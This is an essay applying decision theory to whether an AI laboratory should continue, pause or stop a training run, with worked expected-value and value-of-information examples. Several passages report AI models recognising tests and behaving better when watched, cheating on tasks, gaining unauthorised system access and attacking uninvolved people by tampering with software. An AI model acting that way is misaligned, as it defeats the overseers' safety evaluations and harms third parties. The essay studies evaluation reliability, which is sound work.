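# Deciding whether to halt a system whose long-run value cannot yet be judged

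## The choice between continuing, pausing and stopping

One of the harder problems in decision theory is whether to continue, pause or stop a process that may turn out very good or very bad in the long run, when the people in charge cannot yet tell which. A government with a half-built dam can face this choice, as can a company that sees something alarming while training a powerful AI system. AI companies faced it in earnest in 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards, and Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported a partial pause at Anthropic.

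The people in charge can let the process continue, pause it in a way that allows it to start again later, or stop it for good. "Halt" covers both pausing and stopping, but the difference matters because someone who is far from sure that a process should be abandoned may still have good reason to suspend it.

Some technologies differ from ordinary projects because their valence is in doubt, meaning that we don't know whether the total long-run value of the outcome is positive or negative. Engineers building a bridge know that they want it, even if they worry about its cost or opening date.

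### What a pause interrupts

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mainly of a huge collection of numbers called weights. A training run sets these weights through a very long series of steps. At each step, a computer runs some text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly.

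Hardware fails during long training runs, so engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model from which training can resume. According to Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, a full checkpoint holds the weights, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and metadata such as the current step. Most optimizers for large models keep running averages of past corrections for every weight, and losing those averages can disrupt training when it restarts. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), another paper on checkpointing, also treats the optimizer's state as essential to a successful restart. Storing all this lets a run resume from its last save with little progress lost, but it makes a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the working model, according to Sun and colleagues, who saved every 50 or 100 steps in their experiments.

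Engineers designed checkpoints to survive crashes, but the same files also make it possible to suspend a run for a month to investigate a problem, so a pause is technically reversible. However, a checkpoint preserves only the model. Staff may leave during the pause, and competitors need not wait.

The reason for a pause will often be a safety evaluation, a test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers might ask the model for help with a cyberattack, or give it a task inside a simulated office network and watch whether it oversteps its instructions. The results are useful evidence, but they don't settle whether the system is dangerous. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a large review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI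 Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. CADE's summary of the same review, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, adds that evaluations before release do not always predict what a system does afterwards. A reassuring result can therefore be wrong, and so can an alarming one, since a test may provoke behaviour that would never come up in practice.

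### Acts, states and outcomes

To reason about odds, decision theorists split a choice into acts, states and outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the standard toy example of whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The acts are the walker's options, which are to take the umbrella or leave it. The states are the things outside the walker's control that affect the result, here rain or no rain. Each combination of an act and a state gives an outcome, such as getting wet, or staying dry but having to carry the umbrella.

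The walker then gives each outcome a number for how good it is (decision theorists call the number a utility) and each state a probability. The expected value of an act is the average value of its outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. In the version of the statistician Leonard Savage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, the formula amounts to this:

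EV(act) = Σ P(state) × V(outcome of the act in that state)

An act's expected value is the sum, over all the states, of each state's probability times the value of the act's outcome in that state. Suppose that the probability of rain is 60 percent, and that being dry with the umbrella is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The rule is to choose the act with the higher expected value, so the walker takes the umbrella.

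If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, with free hands best and wet clothes worst, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher, by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order.

The position of zero on the scale is a free choice, since adding ten to every outcome would not change the ranking of acts. An outcome's valence, positive or negative, therefore has no meaning until someone has said what zero stands for. When the question is whether to halt a process, the natural zero is the world in which the process stops. An outcome is then good if it is better than stopping and bad if it is worse.

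### An alarming evaluation midway through a run

Suppose a laboratory is halfway through a training run when a safety evaluation produces alarming results. If the laboratory completes the training, the system will be either good, with a value of +100, or bad, with a value of −400. Stopping has a value of 0. Pausing subtracts 5 from the final value but lets the laboratory run a second test before deciding whether to continue or stop.

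| | The finished system would be good | The finished system would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +100 | −400 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, then continue | +95 | −405 |
| Pause, then stop | −5 | −5 |

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the value of a finished AI system in units like these. The only feature of the table that matters much is that the possible harm is four times as large as the possible benefit.

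Let p be the chance that the system is bad. Continuing then has an expected value of

100 × (1 − p) − 400 × p = 100 − 500p

which falls to zero when p is 20 percent. Below that break-even point continuing beats stopping, and above it stopping wins. Someone who puts p at 15 percent gets 100 − 75 = +25 and carries on, in spite of thinking that there is roughly a one-in-seven chance of a very bad result.

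Informed reviewers may not agree on the 15 percent figure for p. Suppose the laboratory shows the evaluation to several of them, and their estimates range from 5 to 40 percent. Continuing is worth +75 at 5 percent and −100 at 40 percent. Taking the midpoint does not fully solve the problem. At 22.5 percent, continuing is worth −12.5, so a manager who trusts the midpoint would decide against continuing, while one who trusts the reviewer who estimated 15 percent would continue on the same evidence.

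The bottom two rows of the table show that a pause by itself makes every result 5 worse. It can make up for that loss only if the second test might change what the laboratory does next, and the value of such a test must be calculated separately. The example assumes that a pause only provides information, but real pauses are often also meant to give engineers time to repair the system, which would lower p directly.

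### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The laboratory faces ambiguity, meaning that the evidence does not fix a single probability. If every reviewer had said 15 percent, with good grounds, it would instead face risk, meaning uncertainty with known probabilities, as in roulette. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, but for decades many theorists doubted that it made any difference to how a sensible person should act. They reasoned that you can always bet, and that your bets will reveal the probability you have in mind.

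In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, answered them with an urn. It contains 90 balls. Exactly 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody tells you. You will draw one ball at random, and you have two choices to make:

- You can win $100 if the ball is red, or win $100 if it is black.
- You can win $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or win $100 if it is black or yellow.

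People very often bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. Each bet looks sensible because its chance of winning is known (one in three for red, two in three for black or yellow). But no set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely than black, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red, because yellow wins either way in the second choice.

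Ellsberg gathered these responses informally, by asking colleagues. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, stuck to the axioms. But many people kept their answers even after seeing the contradiction, including Savage, whose own axioms forbid the pattern. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) cites a later experiment which also found that people did not change their minds when given a chance to reconsider. These responses show that many thoughtful people treat an unknown probability differently from a known one, though not whether they are right to do so.

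It also shows that ambiguity is not the same as ignorance, since you know that the chance of black lies between zero and two-thirds. The probabilities that are reasonable given the evidence form a set of priors, which in the laboratory's case runs from 5 to 40 percent. Ellsberg expected ambiguity wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, or where people's expectations diverge widely, and he gave the results of research and development as an example. A spread of expert estimates about an unfinished AI system fits that description well. But the laboratory's limits depend on whom it happened to ask, whereas the urn's limits are beyond dispute and anyone can tip it out and count the balls.

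Public policy analysts use a wider term, deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, so the reviewers' disagreement over p already qualifies, but the term is most useful when the disagreement extends beyond the probabilities to the rest of the table.

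### Likelihood, size and valence

Savage describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth left. She can add it to the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to inspect it. She knows what each act would lead to if the egg is good or rotten, and how much she would mind each result, but she doesn't know whether the egg is good. The choice about the training run has the same structure. Continuing is like adding the egg to the bowl, stopping is like throwing it away, and pausing is like using the saucer. The only unknown is how likely harm is.

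Real decisions have other unknowns, such as the size of the harm or the benefit. The break-even chance that the system is bad equals the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm, which is 100/500, or 20 percent, in the example. If the bad system would do 900 units of damage instead of 400, break-even drops to 10 percent. The reviewer who says 15 percent should now want to stop, because continuing has an expected value of −50, even though their estimate of that chance has not changed. Uncertainty about size is close to what Bradley and Drechsler call option uncertainty, in which even someone who knew the true state of the world might not know exactly what an act would bring about. In principle, better forecasting can reduce this uncertainty.

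The remaining unknown is whether an outcome would be good, even if people knew exactly what it was. Bradley and Drechsler call this ethical uncertainty, using "ethical" broadly to cover anything that matters to the person choosing. A buyer may know every specification of a Porsche and a Ferrari and still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety, a question that more facts about the cars will not settle.

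Suppose the reviewers knew exactly what the finished AI system would do. It would take over most paid work, keep everyone comfortable, and leave people with few important decisions. The reviewers could still disagree about whether such a world, lasting for centuries, would be better or worse than the one they have. They would be disagreeing about whether the 100 should be positive or negative. If it is −100, continuing is worse than stopping in both columns, whatever p is, so a second test that bears only on p cannot change the decision.

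The reviewers could add another probability, a chance q that the apparently good world really is good, but their estimates of q could easily vary more than their estimates of p. Some philosophers regard doubts about value as doubts about a special kind of fact, which would make adding q legitimate. Bradley and Drechsler argue, however, that turning uncertainty about values into uncertainty about facts makes the uncertainty more severe. The laboratory would have this problem with q because no safety evaluation measures it and there is no record of similar worlds from which to work out a frequency.

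Time may not settle the matter either. In another of Bradley and Drechsler's examples, someone choosing between the violin and fencing cannot simply rely on their current tastes, because years of practice at either one will teach them to appreciate it. A technology that reshaped how people live would have a similar effect on a much larger scale, and those who grew up with it would judge it partly by standards they had acquired from it.

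## What a pause can reveal and what that is worth

The value of information measures how much the expected result of a decision improves if the people making it first see some evidence, such as what the laboratory might learn from a pause.

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that the system is bad, p, at 15 percent, which makes continuing worth 25. Suppose also that the second test flags 80 percent of bad systems but also 20 percent of good ones.

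### Working out what a test is worth

If 1,000 laboratories were in this position, the system would be bad in 150 of them, and the test would flag 120 of those. The system would be good in the other 850, and the test would flag 170 of those by mistake. So 290 laboratories would get a flag and 710 would get a clear result.

Of the 290 laboratories that get a flag, 120 have a bad system, so a laboratory with a flag should raise its estimate of p to 41 percent. Of the 710 that get a clear result, only 30 have a bad system, so a laboratory with a clear result should lower its estimate to about 4 percent. This method of working back from a result to its likely cause is called Bayes's rule.

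After a flag, at 41 percent, continuing has an expected value of about −107, so the laboratory should stop and get 0. After a clear result, at 4 percent, continuing is worth about +79, so it should carry on. Since 29 percent of results are flags and 71 percent are clear, the expected value with the test is 0.29 × 0 + 0.71 × 79 = 56. Without the test it was 25, so the test adds 31. Subtracting 5 for the pause leaves 51, which is 26 more than continuing at once.

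The general formula follows the same steps:

Value of information = Σ P(result) × [highest EV(act) after that result] − [highest EV(act) now]

The expected values in the first bracket use the updated probabilities. Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that the everyday definition, the change in expected value from before you learn something to after, can be misleading. When the laboratory sees a flag, its expected value drops from 25 to 0, which makes the flag look like a loss. But without the flag, it would have continued with a system whose expected value is now −107, so the flag lets it avoid an expected loss of 107. A clear result adds nothing because the laboratory would have continued anyway. Flags turn up 29 percent of the time, so the average gain is 0.29 × 107, which is again 31.

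A perfect test would flag every bad system and no good ones. Its formula is simpler because each result reveals the true state:

Value of perfect information = Σ P(state) × [highest V(outcome) in that state] − [highest EV(act) now]

With a perfect test, the laboratory would continue in the 85 percent of cases where the system is good and stop in the rest, for an average of 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 = 85. Subtracting 25 leaves 60, before counting any loss from the pause itself. To this reviewer, no information about whether the system is bad can be worth more than that. The imperfect test is worth about half as much, 31, so a pause that loses more than 31 would not be worthwhile with that test.

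Whether false alarms or missed bad systems do more harm depends on p. When p is 15 percent, the laboratory loses 0.85 units for each extra percentage point of false alarms, because it abandons good systems, and 0.60 units for each extra point of missed bad systems. False alarms do more harm here because good systems are nearly six times as common as bad ones, while a bad system does only four times as much harm as a good one does good. The two losses are equal when p is 20 percent, and above that the loss from missed bad systems is larger.

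People who build real detectors face the same trade-off. Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, repeatedly adjusted a monitor for cheating by AI models to reduce its false positives. They then estimated how much cheating it missed by checking it against cases people had found by hand. They treat its counts as lower bounds.

### When no result would change the decision

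The table gives the value of each option for different estimates of p, assuming that the laboratory makes the best use of the test.

| Chance that the system is bad | Continue | Pause and test | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +75 | +70 | 0 |
| 10% | +50 | +59 | 0 |
| 15% | +25 | +51 | 0 |
| 22.5% | −12.5 | +39 | 0 |
| 40% | −100 | +11 | 0 |
| 50% | −150 | −5 | 0 |

A laboratory that follows the test's result gains 80 × (1 − p) from good systems the test clears, loses 80 × p from bad systems it clears, and loses 5 from the pause, for a net value of 75 − 160p. Following the test is better than continuing when p is above about 7 percent, and better than stopping when p is below about 47 percent.

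Although the reviewers disagree about whether to continue or stop, nearly all of them should favour a pause. A reviewer at 15 percent can support it because the test might reveal a reason to stop, and one at 40 percent because it might reveal a reason to go on. The reviewer at 5 percent is the exception, and for that reviewer a pause loses only the 5 units.

The 5 percent reviewer would continue whatever the test showed, because even a flag would raise their estimate only to about 17 percent, below the 20 percent break-even point. A reviewer at 60 percent would stop either way, because a clear result would lower their estimate only to 27 percent. For estimates below about 6 percent or above 50 percent, no result from this test can change the decision, so a pause wastes 5 units. The 7 and 47 percent limits given above are slightly narrower because the test must also be worth more than the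 5 units lost by pausing.

A pause can also be worthless for more ordinary reasons. The company may have promised a customer the finished system and intend to keep the contract whatever a test shows. Or the result may arrive after managers have to decide. In either case, even an excellent test would have no value for the decision, though it might be useful to somebody else.

A pause can also provide evidence on the wrong question. The second test does not reduce the reviewers' doubt about q, the chance that the apparently good world really is good (worth +100 if it is and −100 if it isn't). That doubt makes the test less valuable, because continuing after a clear result now has a lower expected value. With p at 15 percent, pausing is worthwhile only if q is above 62.5 percent. Below that, the laboratory would do better to stop straight away, even though the test is quite good at finding bad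 systems. A different investigation that bore on q might still justify a pause, if anyone could design one.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. The philosopher Brian Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that such evidence raises the expected value whenever it might affect the choice.

The laboratory's numbers illustrate the proof. The next table splits the value of each act by test result, with each entry multiplied by its probability. The table omits the 5-unit cost.

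| | Test flags the system | Test clears the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −31 | +56 | +25 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who chooses now has to pick a single row, and the best row adds up to 25. Someone who waits can pick the best entry in each column, which gives 0 + 56 = 56. Picking the best entry in every column can never give less than the best single row, because you could always pick the same row every time. In symbols, with g(a, r) as the entry for act a and result r:

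Σ over r of [max over a of g(a, r)] ≥ max over a of [Σ over r of g(a, r)]

The left side is the value of choosing after the test, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. They are equal when the same act is at least as good as the others whatever the result, as is true for the 5 percent reviewer.

Others had found this before Good did. Skyrms traces the idea to two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and notes that Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected 1931 paper in which Hosiasson asked why we prefer probabilities that rest on more data.

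The theorem depends on several assumptions, and a laboratory could break any of them.

The chooser must have a precise prior, meaning a single starting probability for each state. The −31 and the +56 both come from setting p at exactly 15 percent. A laboratory that can only place p between 5 and 40 percent has a different table for every value in that range, and some decision rules that work with ranges can make free evidence seem harmful.

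The theorem also requires that gathering the evidence involve no loss. If there is a loss, the theorem guarantees only that the test is worth roughly zero or more before the loss is subtracted. Wheeler describes a common view among Bayesians (people who treat reasoning as the updating of probabilities) that apparent exceptions to the theorem really involve a hidden loss from learning. On that view, the remedy is to include the loss in the calculation, as with the 5 units here. A real laboratory may find this hard, since it would have to estimate what it loses if staff leave or a competitor gets ahead.

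The test must not change the situation or the options. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. A laboratory that trains its model on the scenarios the model failed has a milder version of the problem, because the test measured the old model and the laboratory will use a new one.

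Finally, the people choosing must be certain that they will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who interprets every result perfectly and then picks the worst option. A more plausible case is a company that sees a flag, finds reasons to doubt it and carries on as planned. If it does this half the time, the gain from pausing falls from 26 to 10.5. The gain disappears if the chance that the company acts on a flag is below about one in six. So anyone who proposes a pause has reason to find out beforehand how the managers would respond to bad news.

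Skyrms shows that other conditions can be relaxed. The evidence can be an impression that experts form from reading a model's transcripts, rather than a clear-cut result like a flag, and it can shift their probabilities without making anything certain. The theorem still holds if they regard the process as genuine learning, meaning that today's estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to have afterwards. The laboratory's numbers meet this condition, since 29 percent of 41 plus 71 percent of 4 comes to 15. The condition also implies that a manager who is sure an investigation will make the system look worse should already have lowered their estimate of it.

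Good's theorem also fails in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, as Skyrms points out. In that theory, an act's value depends partly on what choosing it would be evidence of. The failures involve choices that are evidence about a state they don't cause, such as what someone else has predicted you will do. They have little bearing on an ordinary safety test, where the laboratory's decision to look is not evidence about the system.

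### The first alarm as evidence

The laboratory is considering a second test because the first one was alarming. The reviewer already took that result into account in the 15 percent figure, so it would be a mistake to raise the figure again because of it.

If the first evaluation was as accurate as the second, the reviewer believed before the alarm that there was about a 4 percent chance the system was bad. Out of 1,000 training runs, 42 would then produce a bad system, and the evaluation would flag 34 of them. It would also flag about 192 of the 958 good ones, so only 34 of the 226 alarms, or 15 percent, would be real. A test that catches four in five bad systems can therefore produce nearly six false alarms for every true one, because good systems far outnumber bad ones.

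The starting figure of 4 percent is the base rate, the share of bad systems among runs of this kind before anyone examines this one. Differences over the base rate could explain the whole disagreement among the reviewers. If they all accept the 80 and 20 percent figures for the first test, the reviewer who now says 5 percent must have started at about 1 percent, and the one who says 40 percent must have started at about 14. Or they may have shared a base rate of 4 percent and disagreed about the test. To get from 4 to 40 percent, a reviewer would have to think that a bad system was about fifteen times as likely as a good one to set off the alarm. It's worth finding out which explanation is right, because a dispute over the test's accuracy might be settled by trying it on models whose faults are already known. A base rate can't be counted yet, since nobody has a long series of finished AI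 systems with their long-run effects recorded.

There is data on narrower questions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents the company already knew about, but no others of similar or worse severity. The scan was deliberately broad because an earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. As expected, almost everything it flagged was harmless.

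A second test adds the most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the alarm came from a badly designed scenario that makes good models look dangerous. If the laboratory runs the same scenario again, it will probably get the same alarm and lose 5 units while learning almost nothing. The 80 and 20 percent figures for the second test have to hold among systems that have already failed the first, which is a stricter condition than general accuracy. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It considered these evaluations closer to real use than its earlier tests.

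Evidence that a model thought it was being tested weakens an alarm only to the extent that good systems would have done the same thing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case from a test at AISI, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the task by tampering with software they relied on. When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

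### When the system recognises the test

The calculation assumes that a bad system behaves the same in the test as it would elsewhere. If the system can tell that it is being tested and behaves well as a result, the test will miss it more often. Suppose the test flags only 40 percent of bad systems and still flags 20 percent of good ones. After a clear result, the chance that the system is bad is then 12 percent instead of 4. Pausing is worth 27 and continuing is worth 25, so the gain from pausing falls from 26 to 2. The range of estimates for which pausing is the best choice shrinks from 7–47 percent to 14–23 percent. If the test caught fewer than about 37 percent of bad systems, the reviewer who puts the chance of a bad system at 15 percent would do better to skip the test.

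All this assumes the laboratory knows how poor its test has become. If it still believes the 80 percent figure, the pause can do harm. A reviewer who puts p at 40 percent would expect to gain 11 by pausing and following the result but would in fact lose 53, whereas stopping at once would have lost nothing. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because the laboratory is updating on the wrong probabilities.

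Researchers have found a lot of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some had weakened faster than expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

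The question of whether the run was a test came up 96 percent of the time. A model that wonders about this might decide that it isn't in a test, or decide that it is and behave as it would have anyway, so those runs were not necessarily worthless as tests. The laboratory needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction.

Anthropic's own figures for the same model come closer to this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states went through transcripts of automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, giving 6 or more only if the readings connected the model's awareness of being evaluated to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5,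 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, an outsider cannot turn the 43 percent into a corrected detection rate.

Experiments that change what the model believes are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it, so a tester who used only the version with the line would have seen about a fifth of the cheating. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 percent without it and 53 percent with it). This was a couple of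 days' work on one artificial scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes similar evidence from inside an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed some of the internal features that had become more prominent during the model's alignment training. When they suppressed one associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and showed more misaligned behaviour. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on detecting that something was artificial.

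AI agents can also behave worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found this in all six models they studied in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how agents dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, improving its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

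This kind of gap adds false alarms. If the second test still caught 80 percent of bad systems but also flagged half of the good ones, the gain from pausing would fall from 26 to 0.5, about as large a drop as missed detections cause. A laboratory that assumed its models behaved better in tests than in use, and lowered every result to compensate, could therefore make its estimate worse.

The problem extends beyond American companies. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Developers also don't claim to have measured all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations.

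One response is to make tests harder to tell apart from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, takes real conversations with the identifying details removed, keeps the beginning of each one fixed, and looks at how a new model responds. In the example, a method that brought detection back up from 40 to 80 percent would be worth 24 units to the laboratory, nearly five times what it loses by pausing. But old conversations can only show how the model handles the kinds of request people have already made. And no test on a half-trained model can show abilities that will emerge later in the run, so the laboratory can get that evidence only by continuing.

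## Irreversible losses from continuing and from stopping

If some evidence about a system arrives only as its training proceeds, the laboratory may have to take irreversible steps to get it. A choice is irreversible if it closes off options that no later choice can reopen. Publishing a model's weights on the internet is irreversible because nobody can collect all the copies. Buying too many computers is mostly reversible, since the laboratory can resell them at a loss.

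### Quasi-option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision when better information will arrive later. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a simple version of the model. A planner decides how much of a wild tract of land to develop now and how much later. The planner knows the benefits of developing now, but not what the land will be worth later, whether wild or developed. Development is permanent. Benefits are proportional to the area, so the best choice at each date is to develop everything or nothing.

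A planner who works from averages compares the average future value of wild land with that of developed land and plans for the higher one. But someone who waits until the values are known can pick the higher one then. The gain from being able to do this is called quasi-option value:

Quasi-option value = E[max(wild, developed)] − max(E[wild], E[developed])

Here E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The difference is never negative, for the same reason that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision.

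A laboratory that continues to the end of its run is like a planner who develops the whole tract, and one that pauses is like a planner who leaves it wild for now. When p, the chance that the system is bad, is 15 percent, continuing has an average value of 25 and stopping has a value of 0. A manager working from these averages would expect to continue after the pause, so they would value the pause at 25 − 5 = 20 and decide against it. But choosing after the test is worth 56, so the pause is worth 56 − 5 = 51. The manager undervalues the pause by the quasi-option value, which is 56 − 25 = 31.

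Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a real place with partly invented numbers. In the Mexican state of Jalisco, botanists found a perennial wild grass closely related to corn, and breeders hoped to use it to create a better crop. In the example, the expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. The quasi-option value is still $328 million, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that. A planner working only from averages would develop the land for any immediate gain.

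Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the value of information. Quasi-option value compares pausing with a test to pausing without one, and here it is 31. The value of information is how much the test improves the laboratory's best result. Without a test, the laboratory would continue at once and keep the 5 units that a pause would lose, so the test improves its best result by only 26, from 25 to 51. If a pause lost nothing, both values would be 31. If a pause lost 40 units, the laboratory should continue at once with or without a test, so the value of information would be zero, although the quasi-option value would still be 31.

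Irreversibility is a reason to hesitate, but a large enough immediate gain can outweigh it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe quasi-option value as a correction, like a tax on the irreversible choice, for analysts who replace uncertain values with averages. An analyst who has already allowed for what people will learn and how they will respond would count it twice by adding it.

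### Comparing a halt now with going on

Most real processes offer more than two chances to decide. The theory of optimal stopping deals with these by working backwards from the last one. At each earlier date, you compare the value of ending the process now with the average value of going on, assuming that you will choose well at every later date. For a process that can either stop or go on for another stage, the rule is:

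V(evidence now) = max[value of stopping now, result of the next stage + E[V(evidence after it)]]

V appears on both sides because the value of continuing includes the value of the choice you will face next. Bernanke (1980) applies the same reasoning to companies in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, arguing that they should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would lose more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

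The laboratory has a third option, which is to pause. Let W(p, n) be the value of its best choice when its estimate is p and it has time for n more tests, each of which requires a pause that loses 5 units. With no tests left it can only continue or stop, so

W(p, 0) = max[0, 100 − 500p]

and with tests left it can also pause, after which it will have a new estimate, p′:

W(p, n) = max[0, 100 − 500p, −5 + E[W(p′, n − 1)]]

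With one test and a starting estimate of 15 percent, this gives 51 units, as before. A flag raises the laboratory's estimate to 41 percent, which would be a reason to stop if no tests remained. But if the laboratory can test again, a second pause is worth about 9 units, which is better than stopping. Flags come up 29 percent of the time, so the option of a second test adds about 2.5 units at the outset. After a clear result, a second test isn't worth the 5 units it uses, because the laboratory would continue whatever the test showed.

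These figures assume that the second test's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. They also show that when a laboratory can pause again to get better evidence, a bad result that would otherwise justify stopping may justify only another pause.

### When better information favours going faster

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that the prospect of better information always favours the more flexible option when the choice is all-or-nothing. An irreversible commitment has the same expected value however much people learn afterwards, because they can no longer act on what they learn. The prospect of learning more can only raise the value of waiting, so if waiting was already the better choice, it remains so.

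The result can fail when people choose an amount. In Epstein's example, a person divides their wealth between spending now, spending later and investing for a third period. Money spent now is gone, so saving is the flexible choice. The return on the later investment is uncertain, but the person will learn something about it before investing. Better information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also means the person will manage their money better later, so they can afford to spend more now.

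Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how much someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. Epstein finds that better information raises saving if this number is below 1, lowers it if it is above 1, and makes no difference at 1. Suppose someone starts with 100 units, doesn't discount the future, and faces an investment that is equally likely to quadruple their money or leave a quarter of it. If their relative risk aversion is 0.5, they save 71.9 units when they expect to learn nothing and 73.8 when they expect to learn the return in advance. If it is 2, expecting to learn the return lowers their saving from 71.1 units to 70.3.

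In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked a similar question about pollution whose damage builds up over time. When does the prospect of better science justify more precaution today? Their condition involves prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes someone set more aside. Prudence has to be at least twice as large as risk aversion. With utility u and consumption c, that means:

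−u‴(c)/u″(c) ≥ 2 × [−u″(c)/u′(c)]

For someone with constant relative risk aversion α, the left side is (α + 1)/c and the right side is 2α/c, so the condition holds only if α is at most 1. Epstein's savings problem has the same threshold. Economists often assume values above 1, and in this model the prospect of better science would then be a reason for less precaution now.

Other economists think these exceptions matter less than they seem to. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than is generally recognised. The related *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the preference holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, and that it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

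Epstein's exceptions affect how fast to train, but not the choice between continuing, pausing and stopping, because that choice is all-or-nothing. A laboratory that expects much better tests next year could slow down so that more of the run is still ahead when they arrive. Or it could speed up because it expects the tests to help it deal with problems later. To say which is right, we would need to know more about the later harm and about what the tests would allow the laboratory to do.

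### When stopping also loses something for good

In the land example, only development is permanent. But the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Its example is money invested in fishing boats, which have little use beyond fishing.

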